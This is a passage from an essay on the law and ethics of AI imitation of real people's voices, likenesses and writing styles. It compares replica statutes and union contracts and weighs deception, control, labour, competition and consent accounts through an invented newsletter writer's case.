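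The federal NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the country a right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for making or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The 2025 version defined a digital replica in almost the same way as California does. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a revised text on 18 June 2026, but the bill had not become law by early December. Three committee members, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). The trade group NetChoice argues that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties, which could reach $750,000 according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*.

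The Danish government's 2025 draft amendment to its copyright act would let anyone object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other physical characteristics. Performing artists would also have a right over digital imitations of their performances. Both rights would last fifty years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The draft doesn't require the person to be famous or the imitator to be selling anything.

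Japan has relied on non-binding guidance. The Tokyo Ticker reports that in the summer of 2026 a Ministry of Justice study group treated voices as covered by publicity rights, before the Tokyo court said the same in Kenjiro Tsuda's case. The Japan Actors' Union, explaining the group's draft, warned that a character's name alone can point to a particular voice actor, and that labelling a clone "AI" or "unofficial" doesn't excuse it. The American video-game agreement seems weaker on character names, since its rule on prompts mentions only the performer's name. The prompt "Darth Vader" would fall outside that wording, although most people typing it would expect to hear Jones.

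A separate note from Japan's economy ministry discusses how the law against unfair competition might already apply to cloned voices, using the example of an alarm clock sold with an AI version of someone's voice. In October the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that the ministry was considering adding an explicit mention of voices to that law.

The table applies these definitions to four copies. The sound-alike is a synthetic voice that a company made from recordings of a stand-in it chose because he sounds like the person.

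| Rule | What it treats as a copy | Exact voice clone | Deliberate sound-alike | Prose in someone's style | Copy of work habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and television contract | A digital voice or likeness recognisable as an identifiable performer | Yes | Yes, if recognisable | No | No |
| US video-game agreement | A voice made from the performer's own work or by using their name, and objectively identifiable | Yes | Probably not, unless someone typed the performer's name | No | No |
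| California's AB 2602 and AB 1836 | A highly realistic, computer-generated voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York's contract rule | A digital voice or likeness that a layperson could not readily tell from the real one | Yes, if good enough | Only if very close | No | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | For voices, an identifiable sound, actual or simulated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
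| NO FAKES bill | A highly realistic digital voice or visual likeness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Danish draft | A realistic digital imitation of physical characteristics or of an artist's performance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japanese guidance | A voice, as part of publicity rights | Yes, if used for its commercial appeal | Probably, on the same condition | No | No |

A copy can meet a law's definition of a digital replica without giving the person copied a claim. AB 2602 and New York's contract rule decide only whether a clause binds the person who signed it, so neither would help Midler against an agency she had turned down. AB 1836 covers people who have died, so it would not help her while she is alive.

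No rule in the table covers prose style or work habits, because each applies only to a voice, a face or a performance. An employer could give an AI instructions distilled from an accountant's emails without breaking any of these rules, but would need to be more careful about giving it her voice.

### Why the Copyright Office left out style

In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas, which it defined as digital recordings or images that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". It wanted the law to protect everyone, including people with no commercial reputation. Artists and writers had also asked for protection against AI imitations of their styles. The Office took their worries seriously but declined to recommend such protection "at this time".

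One reason was the idea-expression distinction, which leaves artists free to learn by borrowing one another's style. The Office did not want a new right to take away that freedom. It also thought that copyright, trademark and publicity law already gave artists some remedies, and that style is hard to define.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because copyright doesn't protect voices either, yet the Office recommended protecting them. The Office's own definition suggests a better explanation, which is that a replica misrepresents a fact. Someone who hears a good clone of Midler's voice in a car advertisement will think she sang it. A horror story with short chapters and small-town dread doesn't lead readers to think Stephen King wrote it, unless his name is on the cover.

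The economic complaint remains, because an imitator who labels the work honestly can still take an author's readers. Since the Office reported in 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues have found that readers often preferred imitations by fine-tuned models to those by trained writers, so the threat to authors' incomes now looks more serious. But a right in style is still hard to define. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that if the right were vague, it would be hard even to identify whose permission one needed. A songwriter can't list everyone whose style her song might recall, whereas a studio that wants Scarlett Johansson's voice knows whom to ask.

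### The limits of consent

All these rules rely heavily on signed consent, and an actor may have little choice about giving it. SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't consent to a replica. The union argues that producers could always do this, but now have to ask openly and in advance. Since the 2026 contract, producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for wanting a scan, though they don't have to volunteer it.

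Performers are safer refusing digital scanning together than alone. In December 2025, members of the British union Equity voted overwhelmingly to refuse it, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was only indicative, so it measured support for industrial action without authorising it.

Older contracts often contain blanket permission in the small print. Some actors and extras had signed away their "simulated likeness and voice" before the 2023 deal. The union considers such language void but concedes that no arbitrator has decided the point. For performers without a union, EFF expects companies to write waivers into their standard contracts, so a new right would mainly create liability for small creators who didn't know they needed a waiver. AB 2602 partly addresses that objection by voiding vague clauses imposed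 on people with no lawyer or union. But a detailed clause can still be unfair, and a freelancer who needs the work will probably sign it.

The phrase "reasonably specific" is open to dispute. An expert interviewed for Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* cited it as an example of vague wording in the union's summary, but SAG-AFTRA expects arbitrators to read it as requiring a specific description.

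Some uses are hard to describe because nobody has thought of them yet. PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* reports that players soon got the AI Vader to swear and use slurs in Jones's voice, and Epic had to patch the game. A consent form can state whether a script contains slurs, but a live replica has no script. In April 2026 Epic began letting people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk to players. If one of these characters used a performer's voice, Epic could not tell the performer in advance what players would ask it to discuss.

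A replica may also change owners, for instance if a company goes bankrupt, as Lovo did. Under the 2026 film contract, a producer who transfers a replica stays responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. NO FAKES would address unforeseen uses by capping replica licences at ten years. A performer could then renegotiate after seeing how the technology had developed, though a bad licence could do a lot of damage in ten years.

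The company that signs a licence may also lack the right to grant that permission. This problem arises when a record label licenses recordings to a service like Suno. Recording contracts commonly let a label use a singer's name and picture to promote her records, but it is much less clear that they let the label permit strangers to type her name and generate songs she never sang. Anime producers face the same problem, because the right to put a character on an alarm clock doesn't include the right to clone the voice of the character's actor.

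Film actors have secured less control over AI training than over digital replicas. If a studio is paid to license their performances to an outside company for training a public generative AI system, the 2026 contract requires it only to notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence and any payment. Individual actors have no veto, so an actor could refuse every scan and still have her performances used to train a system that generates synthetic actors who resemble no specific person.

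## Why might an imitation wrong someone if nobody is deceived?

People sometimes object to imitations that fool nobody. No viewer mistook Samsung's robot for Vanna White, but she still won damages. The Copyright Office wanted a law against digital replicas because they depict people falsely, but an honest label would remove the falsehood without answering this objection. Either the objection is mistaken, or imitation can breach some duty besides the duty not to deceive.

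Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what that duty might be, and an invented case makes their accounts easier to compare. Dora Pryce writes a weekly newsletter on the restaurant trade, and 4,000 people pay her $6 a month for it. Each issue starts with the price of one dish and subtracts rent, wages and spoiled fish to reach the few cents the owner keeps. She calls landlords "the silent partner" and ends with a rude review someone has written about her. Without asking her, a start-up fine-tunes a model on eleven years of her issues and uses it to produce a weekly column, which it sells for $2 a month. Each column is headed "Written by AI in the style of Dora Pryce", and no subscriber thinks she wrote it.

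### If deception is the whole wrong

On one view, Pryce has nothing to complain about, because imitation wrongs a writer only when it leads people to attribute words to her that she didn't write. She then has to answer for opinions and mistakes that aren't hers. The English rule on false attribution, which Alan Clark used against the *Evening Standard*, protects people from this. Deception also wrongs the audience. Daniel Dennett had let researchers build a model of him, but he wanted governments to outlaw "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human, because he thought they endangered economies and human freedom.

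This view leaves parodists, students and admirers free to imitate anyone, provided they say what they are doing. It also gives imitators an easy way to behave well.

The deception view has trouble explaining what is wrong with some labelled imitations. Suppose someone makes a pornographic video of a colleague and writes "AI-generated" across every frame. Nobody believes that she took part, but few people would say the caption makes the video acceptable. A defender of the view can answer that the wrong here is sexual humiliation, not imitation as such, since a hand-drawn cartoon could also humiliate her. That is partly right, but the video humiliates her more than a cartoon would because it looks so much like her. The closeness of the copy therefore adds to the wrong even though it fools nobody.

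Readers may also see the text without its label. One of the start-up's subscribers might forward three paragraphs to a chef, who recognises the style and assumes Pryce wrote them. A defender of the deception view can reply that the company is responsible for confusion it could have foreseen, so a one-line label at the top of a column may not be enough.

### Speaking as someone else

In the 1780s many German printers reissued popular books without permission from the author or the original publisher. Immanuel Kant tried to explain what was wrong with this in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, which first appeared in a Berlin journal in May 1785. A modern translation is titled *On the wrongfulness of unauthorized publication of books*.

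Kant doubted that ownership could explain the wrong. The buyer of a copy owns that copy, and the author still has his thoughts however many copies other people print. Kant's answer was that a book is a speech as well as a thing. The author speaks to the public, and the publisher delivers the speech in the author's name, as an agent would. Whoever conducts another person's business against that person's will owes them the profits and must make good any loss. An unauthorised printer does just this, so he must pay. (He pays the authorised publisher, because the author has already handed the business over.)

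Kant's argument applies only to speeches. He thought that anyone who lawfully bought an engraving or a cast could copy it and sell the copies under their own name. He also allowed people to abridge, expand or rework a book into a substantially new one, as long as they did not put the original author's name on it. He excused unauthorised translations too, because he thought a translation was a different speech even if the thoughts were the same.

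Kant's argument therefore gives Pryce very little support, because the column is a new text that the start-up publishes as its own. Kant would have condemned it only if it had appeared under her name, which would have made her answerable for words she never wrote.

Kant's argument against unauthorized printing doesn't depend on deception. A pirated book deceives nobody about who wrote it, since the words are the author's. The printer wrongs the author by making him speak through someone he didn't choose. Kant adds that authors have an innate right to stop others from reading their work to the public without consent. Later writers have extended this idea from a person's speech to their whole public identity.

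#### Haemmerli's argument from freedom

Haemmerli (1999), in *Whose Who?*, uses Kant's wider philosophy to defend the right of publicity. For Kant, the one right everyone has from birth is freedom, in the sense of being one's own master. Haemmerli argues that this includes control over the use of one's own person. A photograph or recording is separate from the person, so she needs a further step to extend this control to it. She reasons that in Kant's system any usable object can belong to somebody, and that the person a picture depicts has the earliest and closest connection to it, so they should decide how it is used.

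This right doesn't depend on fame or effort. Haemmerli gives the example of a car company that learns that the comedian Eddie Murphy drives one of its models and publishes a photograph of him at the wheel. A law professor had told her that, because the advertisement is true, Murphy could only be objecting because he wanted a fee. She replies that he might be about to change cars, dislike the advertisement or not want to appear in it, and that the choice should be his. She accepts that free speech might still allow the company to run the advertisement.

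She limits the right by asking how people react to the imitation. It uses someone's identity if they think "this is X", but not if they think "this reminds me of X". Under this test, White's robot would not count as using her identity. A company that sold portable toilets with the phrase "Here's Johnny", which introduced the talk-show host Johnny Carson, would not count as using his either. Actors who dressed and made up as the Marx Brothers in a stage musical would count as using the brothers' identities. The brothers were dead by then, so the audience can't have believed that they were on stage. The test must therefore concern recognition rather than belief, so even a labelled imitation can use someone's identity.

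It is less clear whether Pryce's can. Haemmerli mostly has physical characteristics in mind, such as a face or a voice, though she quotes a line from an 1854 English copyright case: "The order of each man's words is as singular as his countenance". A long-standing subscriber who reads about the silent partner and the spoiled fish may well recognise Pryce at once. Anyone else would probably see only a wry insider writing about money, and Haemmerli says that nobody can own a type.

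The legal scholar Michael Madow objects that a celebrity's image is largely the work of other people, including journalists and fans. Haemmerli replies that this defeats only claims based on having made the image, whereas she argues that the person it depicts has a claim to it. She takes more seriously the worry that her argument assumes a stable self behind the image, when there may be only a series of meanings that depend on who is looking.

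Control over one's public identity could also become control over other people. A critic who calls Pryce a bore changes how the public sees her, and she has no right to stop him. A defender of the control account can answer that the critic speaks about Pryce in his own voice, while the imitator speaks as Pryce. That seems the right place to draw the line, and it is close to where Kant draws it. But a labelled column falls somewhere in between, because the start-up performs as Pryce while announcing that it is not her, as a parodist does.

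#### McKenna's doubts

In *Remarks on the Right of Publicity*, McKenna (2019) looks back on his first academic article, which defended a narrower kind of control. He argued that people express their values through the companies and products they associate with, so using someone's identity to sell things takes away some of her power to say who she is. On that view, Pryce would have a strong complaint if the AI column carried advertisements for a delivery app she had criticised for years.

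McKenna later asked whether a right of this kind would protect much more than existing law against false endorsement does. If it wouldn't, the control account hardly differs from the deception account, at least for advertising. The delivery app example suggests that some difference remains. Readers learn from the label that Pryce has not endorsed the app, but her manner still holds their attention while they read about it.

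McKenna also came to doubt that the right of publicity has a coherent theory behind it. Companies sell data about individuals so that advertisers can target them. The data is valuable because it concerns a particular person, yet nobody treats the sale as a violation of the right. He concluded that the right covers "whatever famous people think costs them money", if they can persuade a court or legislature, except where the First Amendment forbids it. Lemley (2019), a law professor at Stanford, described the right as "unruly" and "poorly cabined" from the start, and as intolerant of free speech. The control account depends on the claim that using a person's identity without permission is wrong in itself, which is hard to defend without appealing to the feeling that one's face, voice or manner is one's own.

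### Living off her work

Pryce might instead complain that the start-up took eleven years of her work. The philosopher John Locke argued that people own their labour, so when they mix it with something that belongs to nobody, the result becomes theirs. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) explains that this argument has always fitted copyright awkwardly. In a 1991 case about a copied telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright requires creativity and that effort alone is not enough.

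Artists say AI companies have taken their creative effort. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued in 2024 that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft and that, if so, many other AI systems do too. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly charges that developers exploit the labour in original works when they collect those works from the web without consent.

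Pryce has lost any say over how the start-up uses her work, and any payment for it. "Theft" is a surprising word for this, because she still has every issue she wrote. Her loss is more like doing a job and not being paid than like having a bicycle stolen.

Pryce made her style partly out of other people's work. Perhaps she learned to start from the price of a dish by reading an older columnist, and chefs told her how much fish they throw away. If taking from others without paying is theft, she may be guilty of it herself.

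The best reply is to separate her style from her issues. She can grant that nobody owns the trick of starting from a price and still claim the roughly 570 issues that the start-up needed to make its model, because she wrote them, even though she inherited the style.

The reply succeeds, but the complaint is then no longer about imitation. On the labour account, the start-up would have taken just as much from Pryce if it had trained a model on her issues and sold software that writes bland menus. If it had instead hired a skilled mimic and trained the model on his writing, it would have taken nothing from her, even if the column sounded exactly like her.

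Locke's argument also limits how much Pryce can ask for. *The algorithmic muse* uses it against people who type a short prompt and claim to own the whole resulting picture, since they would gain far more than their labour contributed. Pryce has a stronger claim than they do, but the model that the start-up fine-tuned had already learned to write from millions of other people's pages. Her labour seems to justify a share of the proceeds rather than a veto over the column.

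*A Shift In Artistic Practices* also compares collecting art from the web to enclosure, when landowners fenced off common land. This is a different complaint from theft. If the start-up fenced off something that belonged to everyone, it wronged the public, and Pryce has no more complaint than anyone else. She can claim both theft and enclosure only if she treats her style as common property and her issues as her own.

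### Taking her readers

A person can also object that the imitator competes unfairly. In 1918 the US Supreme Court ruled against International News Service, a news agency that had copied reports by its rival, the Associated Press (AP), from public bulletin boards and early newspaper editions and sold them to its own customers. Its readers didn't think they were reading AP, and nobody can own the facts in a news report, but the court ruled against the agency because it was trying to "reap where it has not sown".

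Suppose a quarter of Pryce's subscribers switch to the AI column and she loses $6,000 a month. The start-up can charge so little because it didn't spend eleven years learning what readers of restaurant news want. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment showed how cheaply such a rival can now produce its writing.

But every successful competitor takes customers from somebody. If another journalist started a better restaurant newsletter at $2 a month, Pryce would lose the same $6,000 and nobody would have wronged her. Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented in the AP case, thought that knowledge and ideas generally become "free as the air to common use" once people publish them. Readers also benefit from the lower price.

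But the other journalist would have to do her own work, while the start-up makes its product from Pryce's work and sells it to Pryce's former customers. Every new issue Pryce publishes could improve the column that replaces her. This difference makes the complaint stronger for Pryce than for a film star. Haemmerli is sceptical of arguments about reaping what others have sown when they concern a celebrity's image, because the media and the public helped create it, but Pryce wrote the issues herself.

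The Supreme Court also feared that gathering news would stop paying if rivals could take it freely. Likewise, Pryce might give up, leaving readers with a column that has no new information about restaurants. That is a good reason for a law against such copying, but it is based on the readers' interest and doesn't show that the start-up owed Pryce anything.

Unfair competition also doesn't explain why imitation might wrong people who have nothing to sell. A woman whose former boyfriend makes a chatbot from her messages loses no customers.

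### Using what is hers without asking

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone letting himself into your house while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace, and you never find out. You are no worse off, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you who slept there. Ripstein uses the example to argue against the principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He thinks the law should instead protect each person's independence, which includes deciding what others may do with their body and property.

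The woman whose friend put her letters into an AI system was also wronged without being harmed, but her friend had broken a promise, and the man in the bed had made none. If his nap is a wrong, a private imitation might be one as well. Suppose one of Pryce's subscribers trains a model on her newsletter and reads the columns it writes, alone and for fun. He keeps paying for his subscription and tells nobody about the model. He hasn't deceived or competed with anyone, or presented Pryce to the public. If he has wronged her, it is because he used something of hers without asking.

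Oberdiek's *The Trouble with Trespass* (2024) questions how much weight we should put on examples like this. He argues that the legal wrong of entering someone's property is subordinate to battery, which is touching someone without consent, and that the law should therefore not protect things more than people, though it sometimes does. If he is right, the nap is wrong because of what a home means to the person who lives there, and how much an imitation matters may depend on how close the copied thing is to the person. Cloning someone's voice or building a chatbot from her private messages would then be more serious than copying the rhythm of her published sentences.

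A harder problem is that everyone agrees the house is yours, but people disagree about whether Pryce's manner is hers in the same way. The example of the nap shows that there are wrongs without harm, but it can't show that imitation is one of them.

Someone who holds this account can narrow it to things a person clearly controls, such as unpublished drafts, private messages and issues sold to subscribers on stated terms. Using those against her wishes looks much more like entering the house. But she then has no complaint about a mimic who has only read her free issues and never copied a line.

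#### How much a person can agree to

If the wrong is using something without consent, getting consent should remove the wrong. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that consent to the use of data can do this. When people consent to something, they normally know its purpose, can roughly foresee its results, and can change their minds later. A voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks can't foresee everything the model might later say in her voice, such as a political endorsement. If she withdraws her consent after training, the recordings will already have shaped the model's parameters, and removing their influence could mean training it again.

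So if Pryce had agreed that a company could use her issues "to improve writing software", that would not count as consent to the column. The remedy is to ask people for consent to the uses as well as the data. The actors' contracts on digital replicas are already meant to do this.

### A test for digital duplicates

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed the minimally viable permissibility principle, a test meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about what makes imitation wrong. It applies to digital duplicates, which they define as partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Under the principle, making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions in the table.

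| Condition | What it involves | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The person knows who is copying them and why, can inspect the copy before release and can withdraw later | How similar a copy must be before it needs consent, and who may consent for the dead |
| Some positive value | A small benefit is enough, but a fraudster's profit does not count | Whether a small benefit can outweigh the energy the system uses and the poor conditions of workers who prepare its data |
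| Transparency | People who deal with the copy know that it is one | How often they need reminding |
| Reduction of risks | Someone takes appropriate steps against misuse | Which risks, how far to reduce them and who should pay |
| No need for the real person | The setting is not one where the person's own presence matters, such as an evening chat with a spouse | Which settings these are, since customs differ and change |

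Danaher and Nyholm think the condition about risks is the hardest to meet, because digital copies spread easily and are hard to destroy. They believe the model of Dennett met all five conditions. He agreed to it, the researchers were open about what they were doing, and the experiment taught people something.

The conditions are jointly sufficient, but Danaher and Nyholm do not claim that each one is necessary. Pryce's start-up fails the first condition because it never asked her, so it can't use this argument to show that it did nothing wrong. That doesn't prove that it wronged her. Danaher and Nyholm also discuss someone who throws darts at a picture of his boss and wonders whether he may build a digital duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. They are inclined to say no, because the duplicate requires much more personal data and would be hard to keep private. Both reasons concern what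 happens to data, so they would apply less strongly to a model trained on newsletters that the writer had published.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, apply the principle to digital versions of Holocaust survivors and raise some of the doubts in the table, including doubts about similarity, energy use and data workers. They also ask whether a person can agree to being duplicated at all, or whether duplication might be like slavery, to which nobody can truly consent. Conversely, they ask whether someone who privately recreates a former partner needs that person's permission.

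Nyholm has since joined a larger group that takes a different approach. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on harm and proportionality. Permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access support the judgement, and how much each counts depends on whether the duplicate is for medicine, education, memorials or entertainment. This framework makes it easier to allow a useful duplicate of someone who died long ago without leaving instructions. It also seems to make it harder to condemn the subscriber who reads his private imitation of Pryce, since it is difficult to name any harm he does.

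An ethical test also gives people no power to stop a company that ignores it. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* therefore proposes combining Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights.

### Seven versions of Pryce's imitator

The table applies the five accounts to the original column and six variations. Each cell shows whether the imitator has wronged Pryce under that account. Every variation keeps the original facts except where noted.

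| Version | Deception | Control | Labour | Unfair competition | Use without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: labelled, trained on her issues, competing, recognisable, no agreement | No | Yes, if a manner of writing is part of her identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The column appears under her name with no label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The start-up trains on a hired mimic's writing | No | Yes, on the same condition | No | Doubtful, since it takes her readers but not her work | Only if her manner itself belongs to her |
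| One subscriber makes the column for himself and still pays her | No | Hardly, as it presents her to nobody else | Yes, though there are no profits to share | No | Yes, if slightly |
| The label says only "Written by AI", and no reader recognises her | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it takes her readers | Yes |
| She agreed to this column for a fee | No | No | No, if the fee is fair | No | No |
| She agreed, and it appears under her name with no label | No, but it wrongs the readers | No | No | No | No |

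The column that appears under her name is wrong on all five accounts, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Real disputes tend to have the same problem, because people who sue allege as much as they can. David Greene says that Google used his recordings, that listeners recognise him, that he lost licensing work and that nobody asked him. Even if a court accepted all of this, we wouldn't know which part made the conduct wrong.

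The accounts differ most over the hired mimic and the unrecognisable column. The mimic's version sounds exactly like Pryce but uses none of her work, and she has a clear complaint only under the control account. In the other version, the start-up uses all her issues but nobody can recognise her in the result, so she has no complaint under the control account, while the labour and consent accounts still apply. Someone who thinks both versions wrong her needs two accounts, because none of the five condemns both without further assumptions.

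Readers can test their own view of the mimic by imagining that the Ford commercial in Bette Midler's case had shown the words "Sung by Ula Hedwig" in large letters throughout. Anyone who thinks Midler would then have had no complaint probably believes that deception was the main wrong. But those who think the agency would still have wronged her, by having someone perform as her after she had refused, must accept something like the control account. The labour account wouldn't explain that wrong, since the agency didn't use her recording.

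A yes in the table may mark only a minor wrong. The subscriber who reads his private column perhaps owes Pryce an apology if she finds out, if he has wronged her at all, but few people would want a court involved. The start-up that takes a quarter of her income owes her much more, even though the answer is the same in both cases under several of the accounts.

The column that appears under Pryce's name with her agreement shows that her complaint is separate from her readers'. Politicians and celebrities have long put their names to books by ghostwriters, who can't complain about the secrecy if they agreed to it. But readers who pay $6 a month because they believe that Pryce visits the restaurants and does the sums herself can complain, and her consent doesn't remove their complaint. They are in the same position as the fan who sued Sony over the Michael Jackson album.

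Her agreement removes nearly every complaint she could make herself, but how freely she can agree depends on which account other people accept. If everyone thinks that only the use of her issues is wrong, the start-up can threaten to hire a mimic unless she accepts its offer, so she could charge little more than the mimic would. If her manner is also hers to control, the start-up can't make that threat, and she can more easily refuse.

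## Does it matter that a machine does the imitating?

Dora Pryce's imitator could have hired a skilled human mimic to write the column every week. That would have cost more, and many people would have minded it less. A dispute over George Carlin, the American comedian who died in 2008, makes it less clear that they would be right to mind it less.

In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour of new stand-up in a voice like George Carlin's. The introduction presented it as an impersonation that an AI program had developed the way a human impressionist would. Carlin's estate sued. A spokeswoman for the podcast's two hosts then told reporters that one of them, Chad Kultgen, had written the entire script. The hosts settled that April by agreeing to withdraw the special, so no court established who wrote it. If Kultgen did, the listeners who were appalled that a machine had written the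 jokes had heard a man's impression of Carlin in a synthetic voice.

### The case for treating them alike

Hunter S. Thompson typed out pages of *The Great Gatsby* to learn how the sentences felt, and Bob Dylan arrived in New York in 1961 sounding much like Woody Guthrie. Few people think Fitzgerald or Guthrie had grounds for complaint, and audiences pay to see Elvis impersonators who never develop a style of their own. The parity argument starts from cases like these and holds that if people may imitate someone by hand, they may also do it with a tool, unless the tool changes something that matters morally. Anyone who objects only to the machine has to say what it changes.

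AI music companies make a version of this argument. When the major record labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, the companies answered that nobody owns opera, jazz or rap, only particular songs and recordings. Suno compared its software to a child who listens to rock and then writes rock songs, and said "learning is not infringing". Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing Suno reject the comparison. *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities Without Consent* (Bland, 2026) quotes them as saying that a kid trying out a riff "is not the same as creating a name indexed commercial product".

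The companies are right about genres, but Isbell doesn't claim to own one. It is harder to say whether one singer's manner should be as free to copy as the blues. The companies have some historical support, because a genre can begin as one person's manner. Bluegrass takes its name from Bill Monroe's band, the Blue Grass Boys. Monroe left Columbia Records in annoyance when it signed the Stanley Brothers, whom he regarded as imitators. If he had owned his style, he could have stopped them, and bluegrass might have remained the sound of a single band.

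EFF accepts that a singer should be able to challenge an advertisement that uses AI to sound like her. It opposes a wider right over style, partly because public figures have already used the right of publicity against songs, magazine features and computer games. EFF also expects platforms would enforce a style right automatically. YouTube's Content ID system, which compares uploads with rightsholders' recordings, flags so much lawful material that some creators avoid using any music. A filter for style would probably make more mistakes, since it would have no particular recording to match.

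A right over style would also favour the famous over people who happen to resemble them. In 1976 a judge accepted that George Harrison had copied "He's So Fine" subconsciously in "My Sweet Lord", but still found infringement because Harrison knew the earlier song. Applied to style, the same reasoning would make a naturally hoarse young singer liable if she had heard Tom Waits on the radio and couldn't prove that he hadn't influenced her. An obscure singer who had sung that way before Waits would have no such claim against him, because he could plausibly say that he had never heard her.

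These are strong reasons against a broad right. But parity means only that a machine's imitation is no worse than the same imitation by a person, and some human imitations are wrong. Judge Breyer relied on a kind of parity when he held that the rule in *Midler* applies to Google's software as well as to human mimics. To defend the AI column, the start-up would have to show that a human mimic could publish it without wronging Pryce.

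### What the machine adds

The most obvious difference is cost. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning cut the price of a novel's worth of imitation from about $25,000 to $81. Cheapness can't be a wrong in itself, because a mimic who worked for free would be cheaper still. The volume it makes possible is a better candidate, since many imitations can do harm together even if one alone does none. A human mimic writes one column a week, but a model could review every restaurant in the country every morning, until people looking for Pryce found mostly imitations of her.

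The freedom to imitate developed when imitating someone well took time and talent, which limited the number of imitations. That is a good reason to reconsider the rule, though it doesn't make the first column an AI writes in someone's style any worse than the first by a human mimic. Concern about volume also applies to people. Painters in Dafen, a district of Shenzhen in China, have made huge numbers of Van Gogh copies by hand. If volume were what made imitation wrong, a workshop that did the same to a living painter would be doing wrong, but someone who asked a chatbot for one birthday poem in a poet's style would not.

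Another claimed difference is that a mimic learns by practice while a machine extracts a manner from records. A mimic who studies Pryce's issues for a year has done a lot of his own work, which makes the result partly his. But engineers work too, and an imitator's effort doesn't make Pryce any better off. How the imitator got the records may matter more. Independent musicians allege that Suno got round YouTube's technical protection to download their songs, and a court let that claim go forward, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc*. A guitarist who did the same to build a practice library would face the same objection.

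The difference between human and machine imitation is greater when the source is private records. The behavioural clone in Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment worked from 434,085 messages, which the person copied had supplied himself. No impressionist works from that many. A human could misuse private records too, like a secretary who forges letters after years of reading her employer's post, but she could use only what she remembered, while software can use an entire archive.

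A person's imitation is harder to preserve and resell than a machine's. Ula Hedwig could refuse the next commercial, and nobody could sell her ability to sound like Bette Midler without her involvement. A voice clone can't refuse, doesn't age, and may be sold to someone else if its owner goes bankrupt. The closest human equivalent is a manual on how to write like Hemingway, which also outlasts its author, but readers still need talent to use it.

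This makes imitation riskier and gives people good reason to want more control before agreeing to a clone, but it can't turn an innocent imitation into a wrong. If one labelled column in Pryce's manner is harmless, the ability to make more harmless columns isn't objectionable merely because it lasts. The danger is that the next owner will use the model for something worse, such as endorsements, and Pryce will be unable to prevent it.

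Mimics usually work in the same trade as the people they copy, so their colleagues can punish them. In 2008 the legal scholars Dotan Oliar and Christopher Sprigman described how stand-up comedians deal with joke thieves mostly without the law, by bad-mouthing them and refusing to share a bill with them. Someone who uploads AI imitations anonymously has no colleagues who could do this. Human imitators can also renew a trade by going on to develop a style of their own, as Bob Dylan did, but a program that generates newspaper columns will not.

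But companies have reputations too. Grammarly withdrew Expert Review after the experts protested, and OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice. Many human imitators don't share a craft either, including anonymous forgers and the advertising agency that hired Hedwig. A novelist who uses a model to imitate a friend's prose for a joke has as much to lose as any mimic. The difference therefore explains why informal rules that once restrained imitators no longer work well, but it does little to show which imitations are wrong.

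On the unfair-competition account, imitation is wrong when it is sold into the imitated person's own market, whether a human or a machine does the imitating. If the $2 AI column treats Pryce unfairly by depending on her issues while taking her subscribers, so does a human mimic who studies each new issue and sells his own version for $2. Someone who accepts the human version therefore can't object to the machine's on this ground alone. The machine does make such competition more common.

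### Who loses work

Economists have begun to measure how much work generative AI takes from writers, artists and musicians. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job advertisements on a large freelancing website. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing, coding and similar work had fallen 21% compared with advertisements for manual work. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image creation fell 17%. A general slump in freelancing is unlikely to explain the difference from manual work, but employers who stopped advertising may have done the work in-house with AI or dropped it altogether.

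Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace that began to admit AI-generated work. The number of images on sale rose by 78% a month, and artists who didn't use AI began to leave. Buyers gained from the wider choice.

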